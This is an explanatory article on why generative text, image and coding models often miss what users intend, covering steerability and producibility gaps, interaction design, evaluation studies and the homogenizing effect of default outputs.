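# Closing the gap between what users intend and what generative models produce

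## What it means for a model to miss the user's intent

A generative model produces text, images, code or other media in response to a prompt, a request that most people type in ordinary language. The output is often excellent by general standards but can still differ from the particular result the user had in mind. This problem belongs to both human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

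A parent wants a poster for a school concert and pictures a girl playing the cello on the left, under a yellow lamp, with empty space at the upper right for the date and place. The parent types "poster for a school concert, girl playing the cello". An image model returns a good poster, but it doesn't match what the parent pictured. The girl sits in the middle, in blue stage light, and a swirl of musical notes fills the corner meant for the text.

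The parent's *goal* is the whole result they want, including the parts they didn't put into words. The line they typed is an *underspecified request* because many different posters satisfy it, but the parent would accept only a few of them.

### Two causes behind the same wrong poster

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property of an AI that is "trying to do what you want it to do". A system that tries to help but guesses wrong is still aligned under this definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, gives a definition that is easier to test, under which a model is intent misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, although it could have produced the preferred output and could tell that the user wanted it. The blue poster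 need not fail either test, since nothing in the request pointed to a yellow lamp. That result is reasonable for someone worried about AI systems working against people, but it does not help the parent much. For studying everyday use, a plainer definition works better, in which a model is intent-aligned on a request when it does what its user wants.

A model can miss the user's intent in two ways. The user may state the goal and the model may fail to produce it, as when a parent writes "girl at the left" and the girl appears in the middle. Or the user may never state the goal. Both failures could produce the same picture, but they need different fixes. A parent who has already written "left" gains little by writing it again, and needs a better model or some control other than words. If the parent never wrote it, they need a way to communicate it to the model.

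In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands themselves. They analyzed 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% (one episode could carry both labels). They attributed 36.49% of the episodes to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and 15.36% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. The misreadings tended to be plausible. For example, a developer asks for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and the agent builds an endless scroll.

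In these figures, episodes where the agent did not follow an instruction it was given outnumber those where the instruction was incomplete by more than two to one, so better communication would not fix a good part of what developers complain about. The ratio is uncertain, however. A language model assigned the cause labels and matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time; the experts had agreed with each other on 65% before discussion. For another 26.85% of episodes, the cause could not be identified from the log. The method also picks up only complaints, and developers are more likely to notice and complain about a broken rule than a gap the agent fills in a tolerable but unwanted way. Tang and colleagues expect their data to cover constraint violations more completely than the errors developers quietly work around.

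Better training can address a model's failure to follow instructions. But when the user's goal never reaches the model, the problem lies in the interaction, and it would remain even if the model followed every instruction perfectly.

### From the goal to the output and round again

In any exchange with a generative model, the user forms a goal and expresses it, the model fills in the details left unstated, and the user inspects the output and tries again if it falls short. Information about the goal can be lost at each step.

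A model can miss the user's intent because the user hasn't fully formed it before typing. In *Cognitive Engineering*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1986) separated the goal, which is the state a person wishes to reach, from the intention, which is the decision to act to reach it. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) points out that interface researchers mostly took the intention for granted, since somebody who clicks a Bold button has presumably decided on bold. A prompt box has no buttons to help the user decide. The paper gives the example of the request "Write a toast for Taylor", which leaves out that Taylor is the writer's best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, and that the toast should last about five minutes, include a joke and mention golf. The user has to think of these details as well as type them, a difficulty the paper calls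 the gulf of envisioning.

The next difficulty is putting the intent into words. The parent may know exactly how much of the corner has to stay empty but not how to describe it. Even "at the left" is ambiguous, since it could mean the viewer's left or the girl's.

Next the model fills in the many details the prompt leaves out. A poster of a girl has to have some lighting, a background and an age for the girl, whether or not the prompt mentions them. A model's *default output* is what it produces where the user has specified nothing, such as the blue light in the parent's poster.

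A text model's output also depends partly on chance. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Raising a setting called temperature increases the chance of drawing unlikely tokens.

Many image models work by diffusion. They start from random noise and turn it step by step into a coherent picture, with the prompt steering each step. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) remark in *Interactive AI Alignment* that this process is foreign to how most people make images. The computer generates the starting noise from a number called the random seed. Reusing the same seed, prompt and settings gives the same or nearly the same picture. Changing only the seed gives a different one.

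A single output is one of many that the same prompt could have produced. The Codex paper shows eight attempts at each of several small programming problems, all sampled at temperature 0.8. One prompt asked for a function that recognises prime numbers and included seven worked examples. Three of the eight programs were correct, and one of the five wrong ones contained only a note that somebody should implement the function. On a problem about splitting a string into words, one attempt in eight was right. Users may not realise how much outputs vary, because the chat format can hide this randomness, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. A new seed might put the cellist at the left, but only by luck, because the model still has no information about where the parent wants her.

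At the inspection step, the user compares the output with the goal. The parent sees immediately that the girl is in the wrong place, but may not notice that there is no room for the date until they try to add it. With text and code, the user may never notice the mismatch. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model examine 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They call one very common pattern the silent mismatch, in which the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it.

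That 79% should be read with care because most of the conversations consisted of a single user message, so the user had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single messages. The failure rate dropped considerably and most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user read the new answers, so the absence of complaints was nearly guaranteed. Even the 50% in longer conversations is large enough to make a lack of complaints poor evidence that users got what they wanted.

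If the user does notice, the loop starts again with *refinement*, a change to the prompt or to the output itself. Norman traced one such round with a letter on a 1980s word processor. The writer looks at a printed draft and intends first to improve its appearance, then more specifically to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs, and finally to swap one formatting code for another throughout the source file. The writer then has to format and print the letter again to see whether the changes worked. Norman warned that in real activity people skip or repeat steps, and that looking at a result often gives them new goals, as when the parent who sees the blue light may decide to keep it.

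### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Norman described the trouble in this loop as two gulfs between a person and a machine. The *gulf of execution* separates the person's goal from the actions the machine accepts. The *gulf of evaluation* separates what the machine displays from a judgement about whether it meets the goal. He divided the activity into seven stages, starting with establishing the goal. The person then crosses the gulf of execution by forming an intention, specifying the actions and executing them, and crosses the gulf of evaluation by perceiving the machine's state, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal.

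His bathtub example shows both gulfs. The bather faces a gulf of execution because he cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the two taps control the rates of hot and cold water. Total flow is the sum of the two rates and temperature depends on their ratio, so to make the bath hotter at the same flow, he has to turn both taps at once. If the hot and cold water also come out of separate spouts, he faces a gulf of evaluation, because he can hardly tell whether the mixture is right. A single lever that moves one way for flow and another for temperature narrows the gulf of execution by letting him control each directly.

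The parent is in much the same position. The parent cares where the girl sits, what colour the light is and how much of the corner stays clear, but the machine accepts a string of words. The controls also interact, so adding "yellow lamp" to the prompt may rearrange the whole picture. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), by Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, proposes asking of any language for addressing a machine whether users can say what they want in it, and whether they can say it concisely. English can express "school concert" concisely, but it takes many words to give the exact position of a cello. The paper also contrasts interfaces built as a conversation, where the user describes a world, with interfaces built as a model world, where the user acts on the objects directly. In a model-world interface, the parent could fix the poster by dragging the girl to the left.

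It is unclear whether prompting has narrowed or widened the gulf of execution. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that prompting has narrowed it because users no longer have to work out a sequence of operations. They argue that the difficulty has shifted to forming the intention, and that unpredictable outputs may make evaluation harder. Terry and colleagues start from the same change, that people invoked operations in older software but now describe an outcome and leave the operations to the machine. They conclude that the gulf of execution has split in two, and they set out three kinds of agreement that a user and a model have to reach.

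*Specification alignment* is agreement between the user and the system on what to produce. It belongs mainly to the expressing step, and it includes checking that the system has understood the request as the user meant it. Given "Write a TODO app", a coding assistant might reply that it will use JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items. The user can then correct this plan before the assistant writes any code. The check can also come after a first attempt. Terry and colleagues think checking afterward is often more efficient when a wrong attempt matters little, as with a poster, but a bad idea when the system's actions are expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo.

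*Process alignment* is agreement between the user and the model on how to produce the result. It concerns the step where the model fills in what the user left unspecified. The research system PromptPaint lets the user swap one prompt for another while an image is being generated. The commercial image generator Midjourney has a "chaos" setting that changes how varied its pictures are, but the user gets no indication beforehand of what a given value will do. The gulf that corresponds to process alignment is related to both of Norman's gulfs, execution and evaluation, because a user who can see how a model reached a result can also judge the result better.

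*Evaluation alignment* covers the inspection step, which involves helping the user verify that the output meets the goal and also understand the output, which is harder. Users need little of this help with a picture but a good deal with several hundred lines of code.

Terry and colleagues use "specification alignment" to mean something separate from quality. An image may be photorealistic but omit details the user asked for, or include them all and still look poor. The parent's poster has high quality but low specification alignment. Failures of specification alignment include both goals that never reach the model and details that the parent requested but the model left out. Someone who sees only the image often cannot tell which of these happened, which may be part of why the experts in the coding study had such trouble agreeing on causes.

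None of the three has to come from the prompt alone. The user can choose among several *candidates* (outputs generated for the same request), revise over several turns, answer questions from the model, let the model infer missing details from files and past conversations, or use a sketch or other *structured control* (an input with a fixed meaning). These methods differ in what the user has to do and in how close they bring the user to the best output the model can produce for the goal, a property known as steerability.

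## Measuring whether users can reach the output they want

Researchers usually evaluate an image model only on the images it generates. Two common metrics, Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance, measure the quality of those images but not whether a user can get the particular image they want. Testing with users only partly solves this problem, because a plain success rate combines two kinds of failure. When a user never gets the image they want, the model may be unable to produce it, or it may be able to but hard to direct.

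In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) use a line of algebra to separate what a model can produce from what users can get it to produce, then measure how hard the models are to direct.

### Splitting the user's shortfall

Let $X$ be the set of all possible outputs, for instance every poster anyone could draw. A model $m$ can generate only some of them, which form its *producible set*, $S_m$. The user guides the model through a *steering mechanism*, which for most image models is a text box. A reward function $r$ scores how well each output serves one user's goal, so the parent's $r$ is high for posters with the cellist at the left under a yellow lamp and lower for the blue one. The output that a user with reward function $r$ ends up with after using the model is $h(m,r)$. It depends on the user's skill and how many tries they get, and it always lies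 in $S_m$.

Write $r^*_X$ for the highest reward that any output in $X$ would earn, and $r^*_{S_m}$ for the highest reward among outputs the model can generate. The user's shortfall is $r^*_X - r(h(m,r))$. Subtracting $r^*_{S_m}$ and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it:

$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{\left(r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}\right)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\left(r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))\right)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

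Neither gap can be negative. $S_m$ is a subset of $X$, so its best output can't be better than the best in $X$. The user's result comes from $S_m$, so it can't be better than the best output in $S_m$.

Suppose the parent scores posters from 0 to 10 and tries three programs, with these invented scores:

| | Best imaginable | Best it can produce | What the parent gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
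|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Program with one fixed poster | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Model A can make a better poster than model B, but the parent is better off with model B. A program that returns the same poster for every prompt has no steerability gap but is useless, so Vafa and colleagues want to measure both gaps. General comparisons between models average over the reward functions of many users.

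The boundary of $S_m$ needs some care with text. An output that would appear once in a trillion tries is not producible in practice, but unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every string has some tiny probability. If any nonzero probability counted, a language model could produce almost anything, and almost every failure would be a failure of steering.

### Asking people to copy what the model has already made

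To measure the steerability gap directly, researchers would need two things they rarely have: the user's reward function and the best output in $S_m$. The reward function is in the user's head, and nobody can search every image a model might generate to find the best one.

Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling an output $x_g$ from the model, showing it to a person, and asking that person to make the same model produce it again. This instruction sets the goal, so the reward is $r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$, where $d$ is the distance between two outputs as judged by a second group of people. An exact copy has distance zero. Since the model has already produced $x_g$, the best producible reward is also zero and there is no producibility gap. The steerability gap is then $d(x_g, h(m,r))$, the distance between the target and the person's copy.

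This test covered ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of Flux, and Photon-flash. The prompts for the goal images were random captions from a public dataset. The 277 participants, recruited and paid through the survey platform Prolific, worked on 554 goal images. Each participant had five prompts per image and saw each result before writing the next prompt.

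Separate raters then said how satisfied they would be with each picture if they had been trying to produce its target. They were unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts, "very unsatisfied" with 27%, and "very satisfied" with only 10%. The fifth picture was often no closer to the target than the first.

The models differed less than one would expect from their ages. Raters scored Photon-flash highest and DALL-E 2 lowest, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones in the same family. On DreamSim, an automatic score designed to mimic human judgements of visual similarity, DALL-E 2 averaged 0.52 and the other nine models averaged between 0.62 and 0.70.

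Vafa and colleagues ran another survey in which people could set the random seed themselves, on the eight models that allow it, and the average similarity barely changed (0.674 with the choice, 0.672 without). This is perhaps not surprising, since there are more than four billion seeds and the choice mostly helps someone who already knows which one to pick. Not telling participants the seed behind the goal image seems fair for a test of everyday use, because real users don't know which seed to pick either.

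### Bad descriptions or disobedient models

A poor copy of the goal image can mean that the participant described it badly or that the model didn't follow a good description. To tell which, Vafa and colleagues showed raters a participant's prompt, the goal image, and the image the model generated from that prompt, and asked which image the prompt described better. If the participant described the wrong thing and the model followed the prompt, the prompt should fit the generated image better. The researchers call the share of cases where the prompt fits the goal image better *prompt-output misalignment*. It averaged 54% for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts.

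They take this as evidence that the models often fail to draw what people describe, even when the picture is within the models' ability. The first-prompt figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a sparse prompt says "girl playing the cello" and both pictures show exactly that, the rater has no basis for choosing, and the answers will split about evenly. A model that followed every prompt perfectly could therefore score near 50% if its users wrote sparse prompts. The individual models scored between 45% and 64% on first prompts, with standard errors of six or seven points, so most of them can't be distinguished from an even split.

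On the fifth prompts, misalignment rose for eight of the ten models, up to 70% for Ideogram-v2-turbo and 72% for DALL-E 2. Most likely, participants kept adding accurate details about the goal image, and the models kept leaving some of them out.

The steerability gap therefore includes both kinds of failure from the concert poster example, details the user never states and details the user states but the model drops. Dropped details did contribute to the gap in these models, but we can't determine how much from the misalignment score, because it records a choice between two pictures and doesn't measure how much of the target the prompt covered.

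### The same test with headlines

For language models, Vafa and colleagues had a model rewrite a real news headline in a particular style and tone. They showed participants both versions and asked them to write instructions that would make the model turn the original into the rewrite. Participants could not use words that appeared only in the rewrite, so that they couldn't just tell the model to repeat it.

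In one case, the original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" and the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article. After four rounds of added instructions, the model returned "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character". This is a good headline, but it lacks the goal's scholarly tone and its reference to *The Sopranos*.

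The study tested five models, with 62 participants, 118 goal headlines and 2,030 ratings from 70 other people. Raters were very satisfied only 17% of the time (18% in the preprint's results table). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lowest at 15% and Gemini 1.5 Flash highest at 21%, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 in between. The average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, just above the midpoint.

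This result is hard to apply to ordinary writing because the task banned certain words. Someone who wants the word "progeny" in a headline can normally type it, so I expect people would do noticeably better without the ban.

### Fewer seeds, easier steering

Vafa and colleagues tried a less extreme version of the table's fixed-poster program on a real model. They limited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three random seeds and compared these versions with the unrestricted model. To measure steerability, they ran the copying survey again, generating the goal image and every attempt from the allowed seeds. In the one-seed version, each attempt started from the same noise as the goal image.

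The researchers tested producibility differently, by generating 50 images with models from outside the Stable Diffusion family and looking for the closest match that each restricted version could make. Nobody can search all possible prompts, so they slightly varied the prompt behind each image, tried up to 30 combinations of prompt and seed, and kept the best match. This gives only a rough lower bound on what each version can do.

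With fewer seeds, people's copies came closer to their targets, but the model's best matches to outside images got worse. A developer could therefore raise a steerability score just by making the model's output less varied. This trade-off does not always hold, since people steered DALL-E 3 no worse than DALL-E 2, even though DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated.

### Copying a target and pursuing one's own goal

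Asking participants to copy an image probably makes steering look easier than it is. Participants can check every detail against a finished image on the screen, whereas the parent has a half-clear picture in mind and may change it after seeing the first poster. The goal images were also generated from ordinary captions by the same model that had to reproduce them, while someone with an unusual idea may want something the model rarely draws.

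In another respect, the copying task makes steering look harder. Only one picture earns full reward, and every difference from it lowers the reward, even in details nobody would care about if they had come up with the goal themselves. The parent would accept several posters and doesn't care about the colour of the curtains, so they have much more room to succeed.

Which of these effects is larger surely depends on the task. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* separates tasks with a clearly defined goal from creative ones, where people explore and pick what they like. It places the work of Vafa and colleagues in the first group. Their 60% figure is therefore better evidence about a designer who has to match an existing picture than about a person who wants a charming picture for a birthday card.

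Some direct evidence also suggests that copying is a separate skill. In *AtelierEval* (2026), people and language models wrote prompts for image models. When the task was to imitate a picture, language models with instructions for skilled prompting scored 76.1% using the image model GPT-Image-1, ahead of human experts at 70.4%. When the task was a written description with constraints to satisfy, skilled humans scored 81.5% with the same image model, while the language models scored between 46% and 48%. A ranking of prompters or models from a copying test may therefore not hold for people who have to work out a picture from what they need.

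### Measuring which way the output misses

A similarity rating measures how far an output is from what the user wanted, but not in which direction. A rewritten headline might be too long, too stiff, or right in tone but wrong in vocabulary. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the direction by treating each text as a point in a *goal space* with four coordinates, each scaled from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Simple formulas compute all four, so a surprising result can't come from erratic scoring by a model acting as judge.

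A user starts with a source text at the point $z_0$ and wants a version at $z^*$. The model returns a text at $\hat{z}$. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between $z^*$ and $\hat{z}$, written $\lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$. It has one component along the line from $z_0$ to $z^*$ and another perpendicular to that line.

Suppose a text has reading difficulty 0.4 and formality 0.5, and the user wants difficulty 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.8 and formality 0.7. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$. The user asked for an increase of 0.3 in difficulty and the model overshot by 0.1, so the *miscalibration* is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Undershooting by 0.1 would give the same score. The unrequested 0.2 rise in formality is a *side effect*. Chang and colleagues divide it by the total distance the text moved, which is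 about 0.45 here, so the side-effect score is also about 0.45.

The choice of goals matters as much as the formula. People often ask for longer, more formal text but seldom for shorter, more formal text, so a test built from chat logs can hide poor coverage of the rarer requests. Chang and colleagues spread their goals evenly across the space. They used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, and each goal changed three of the four attributes.

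The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better at moving the right distance, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved, and even the lowest median, from Llama 3.3 70B, was 0.718. In a typical rewrite by that model, the unrequested movement was almost three quarters the size of the whole movement.

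Part of the cause seems to be that models change separate attributes together. When asked for harder text without any mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal too. Its error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, as a teacher might when asking for a difficult text in a chatty voice.

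Picking the best of several attempts lowered the error, so better rewrites were within the models' range and at least some of the shortfall comes from steering rather than producibility. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B Llama model with steering error as the penalty, in a simpler space with only difficulty and formality, the mean error also fell, from 0.300 to 0.119. When they penalised only side effects, these nearly vanished, but the error rose to 0.386 because the model no longer moved texts the right distance. A model can always avoid side effects by changing nothing, and before training this one had returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of the prompts.

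No people take part in the test. A template turns each goal into a sentence such as "make this slightly more formal", so the test skips the step where a user works out a goal and puts it into words. It shows how much goes wrong even when the goal is already stated. The formulas are also narrow, since the formality score counts parts of speech and a reader may judge formality by other features.

### Which outputs a conversation can reach

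Chang and colleagues test a single request, but users can reply with corrections. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use two ideas from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, to study which outputs users can reach over a whole conversation. The paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *A Formal Controllability Toolkit for Black-Box Generative Models*, and the software is public.

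The first step is to choose a property of the output to measure, such as formality or the number of cars in a picture. The *reachable set* for an opening prompt contains every value of that property that some sequence of user messages can produce. A value is *controllable* if users can reach it from all openings, or in the practical version from nearly all of them. To estimate which values are controllable, the toolkit samples many openings, runs many conversations from each, and keeps only the values that appeared for every opening.

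The useful part is a rule for how many conversations are enough. Sort the possible values into $N$ bins and ignore any bin that a random conversation lands in with probability below $p$. The chance that $m$ conversations all miss a particular remaining bin is at most $(1-p)^m$. If that chance is no more than $\delta/N$ for each bin, the chance of missing any of them is no more than $\delta$. Solving for $m$ gives

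$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

The theorem also requires at least $N$ conversations. With ten bins, $p = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, 104 conversations from one opening are enough, regardless of how the model works internally. The threshold $p$ also excludes outputs that the model can produce but almost never does.

Cheng and colleagues tried this on three small language models, asking for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, an automated user reported the score it had asked for, the score the story received, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Even with this feedback, which is more exact than most real users give, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns when the first prompt was a plain request. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range, but SmolLM3-3B still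 did not. The models also tended to overshoot the target instead of settling on it.

A model may be able to write at every level of formality and still miss the one a user requests. Larger Qwen models reached more of the range, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Image models were asked to draw between 0 and 20 copies of an everyday object on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. The models did worse at placing an object in a given corner or in the centre than at counting. Some tasks were easy, though. The language model Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length.

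The guarantee holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher samples. A cleverer wording might still reach a value that no sampled conversation reached, so these results describe a model together with a way of prompting it. The toolkit lists which of the sampled messages produced which values, but Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a method for choosing the right message.

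### Models newer than the tests

The image models in the copying study date from 2022 to 2024, and the headline models from 2024. Chang and colleagues cover models only up to the first half of 2025, and Cheng and colleagues report mostly on small open models. No one appears to have published a repeat of the copying study on 2026 models, so nobody knows what its 60% figure would be today. *AtelierEval* comes nearest, but it uses GPT-Image-1, which is from 2025, and its scores count how many requirements are met rather than measure whether people are satisfied.

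Newer image models follow detailed prompts better, which should shrink the part of the gap that comes from dropped details, but a gap remains on hard requests. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests image models on deliberately difficult tasks, such as drawing things that contradict everyday experience or follow a symbolic system. Under strict marking, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 33.0. The image model could already produce the better pictures, but the original prompts did not bring them out. Some of the gain may have come from the language model solving puzzles that the image model could not, rather than just rewording the prompts.

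No user had a goal of their own in that test. *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of a tool for exploring surface textures, provides a little evidence of what users find, as its participants also worked with Google's earlier Nano Banana model. They praised the model's control over detail and said it faithfully produced what they asked for, provided they could describe the target clearly. Their main complaint was the effort of putting a texture into words, and some felt that prompting "can only express what is already in my head".

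## Why short prompts give good results but miss particular targets

A short prompt leaves most of the output open, and the model fills in the rest with whatever is usual. The usual choices tend to go well together, so the result is often good. But a parent who asks for a poster may get a good one that isn't right for them, because only a small share of good posters would be.

Suppose the prompt mentions none of the ten details the parent cares about, such as where the girl sits, the colour of the light, the empty corner, her age and the style of drawing. Suppose also that each of the model's defaults is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. On average, eight of the ten details come out right, so the poster looks close to what the parent wanted. The chance that all ten are right is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If the parent states five of the details and the model follows all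 five, the chance rises to $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

The 11% figure depends on the ten details being independent. If they either all matched or all missed, the chance would be 80%. They probably cluster somewhat, since a parent who wants one traditional thing tends to want several. That makes 11% too low for a parent with conventional taste and too high for one with odd taste.

The 0.8 is also a share of parents, not of attempts. If a model nearly always draws blue stage light, it suits the parents who like blue, but a parent who wants a yellow lamp may keep getting blue no matter how many times they try.

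### How much a sensible user would say

Writing a more detailed prompt takes effort, and *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how much effort is worthwhile. A number $\theta$ represents one user's preference on one feature, such as the length of an abstract. Across the population, $\theta$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The AI has access to this distribution but not to the individual user's $\theta$.

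The user sends a signal $s$, which is $\theta$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_U^2$. The signal stands for the whole interaction, including follow-up messages and edits, and more effort means less noise. The AI takes account of how noisy the signal is and returns the output with the smallest expected squared error:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,s + \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,\mu$$

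This is a weighted average of the signal and the population mean. A vague signal gets little weight, and a user who sends nothing receives $\mu$, the default output.

Let $w$ be the weight on the mean. The expected squared error for a user at $\theta$ is then

$$w(1-w)\,\sigma^2 + w^2(\theta-\mu)^2$$

The left-hand term comes from noise in the signal, and the right-hand term comes from the pull toward the mean. The signal carries $-\tfrac12\log_2 w$ bits of information, so $w$ is 1/2 at half a bit and 1/4 at one bit. Conveying $\theta$ exactly would take infinitely many bits.

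With mean 0 and variance 1, the errors for two users are:

| Information sent | User at 2 | User at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0.09 |
| Half a bit | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| One bit | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The user at 2 has rarer taste than about 95% of people, and half a bit removes more than two thirds of her error. The user at 0.3 does best by saying nothing. If he sent half a bit, his signal could easily land at 1 or −0.5, and the AI would move halfway toward it. He would have to send about 1.7 bits to get a better result than the default, which is a lot of effort to remove an error of 0.09.

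Each user picks the signal that minimises error plus $\lambda$ times information, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to effort. (Castro and colleagues use natural logarithms for the information term, so one bit counts as about 0.69 units.) When $\lambda$ is 1, the user who wants an output of 2 does best with about 1.1 bits. Her error is then 0.36 and her effort 0.76, for a total loss of 1.12. Her output averages 1.57, short of her target.

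She can also do the task by hand and get exactly what she wants at a fixed cost. If that cost is 1, she should do it by hand, because 1 is less than 1.12.

### Who settles for the default

In this model, what people do depends on how far they are from the mean. With both costs set to 1, about 61% of people are within 0.87 of the mean and accept the default output. About 24% are further out and send a signal, and the 15% furthest out work without the AI.

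Users just inside that 0.87 boundary end up furthest from what they wanted. They accept an error of nearly 0.75, about twice the error the user at 2 would have if she used the AI. The default differs from their taste, but not by enough to make correcting it worth the trouble. A parent who mildly dislikes the blue light but prints the poster anyway is in this position.

This model has only one feature, but a poster has many. Suppose ten features vary independently and each takes the same effort to describe. The chance that one person is close enough to the mean to accept the default on all ten is $0.61^{10}$, which is less than 1%. Almost everyone would therefore reject the default on at least one feature, even though most people would accept it on any given one. Castro and colleagues expect their qualitative results to carry over to many features but leave that model to future work.

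Because the AI mixes every signal with the mean, users' outputs are on average closer to the mean than their preferences are, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If everyone uses the AI, the outputs also vary less than the preferences do, and they vary even less when effort is more burdensome. Castro and colleagues call this *homogenization*. It happens even though the AI in the model makes the best possible use of what it receives and the users are fully rational. Castro and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from generative AI made short stories more creative but also more alike.

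Homogenization can get worse if AI-assisted work becomes training data for the next AI. The new AI learns a narrower range of preferences, so unusual users must specify what they want more precisely to get the same result, and some give up. Castro and colleagues prove that if everybody uses the AI and all preferences lie within some fixed distance of the mean, all outputs collapse to the default after finitely many rounds. Letting people work by hand prevents a full collapse, because the most unusual people stop using the AI and their own work adds variety to the data. In a simulation that started with a variance of 1, adding work from the most unusual 1% of people in every round kept the variance at 0.57, while adding work from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05.

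The averaging in this model suits a feature like length better than one like light. Someone who wants yellow or blue light doesn't want a colour halfway between them, and an image model would normally draw one or the other. Castro and colleagues note that an AI that sampled from the likely preferences instead of averaging them would still homogenize, though probably less. How much variety real models keep depends on their training.

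### Captions that leave things out

Image models learn from captioned pictures, and captions omit most of what is in a picture. Few people who photograph a round cookie write "round cookie", so training repeatedly pairs the word "cookie" with round cookies and gives the model little practice at taking the shape from the caption.

*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured variety in 720,000 images from 12 models. All the models showed limited variety, and the stronger ones showed less. Cookies, for example, were round 98% of the time. The paper names underspecified captions in the training data as a key reason. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives other examples of what a bare prompt may produce, such as a man in a white coat for "a doctor" and a tall, tiered white cake for "a wedding cake".

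A model's narrow defaults matter less when users can easily override them, and often they can. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross et al., 2025) scored four image models on two abilities, using 30 everyday kinds of object. The "Does-It" score is high when a model produces a balanced mix from a prompt that leaves an attribute open, and the "Can-It" score is high when the model shows an attribute that the prompt requests. By default, the models drew passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds, but some of them could produce military aeroplanes, glass tables and flying birds when asked.

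As one ability improved, the other tended to decline. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.815 on Does-It and 0.299 on Can-It, while one with 8.1 billion scored 0.799 and 0.374. The differences are small, and the largest model, FLUX.1-dev, broke the pattern on Can-It with 0.326. Varying guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, gives a cleaner comparison within a single model. Raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 increased the Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315 and lowered the Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802. Making a model follow the prompt more closely can therefore also make its pictures more predictable in details the prompt doesn't specify.

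Teotia and colleagues also compared one model's defaults with its training images and found a correlation of 0.85. So defaults mostly reflect what is common in the training images, with some exceptions. For example, flying birds were fairly common in those images, but the model seldom drew them unless prompted to.

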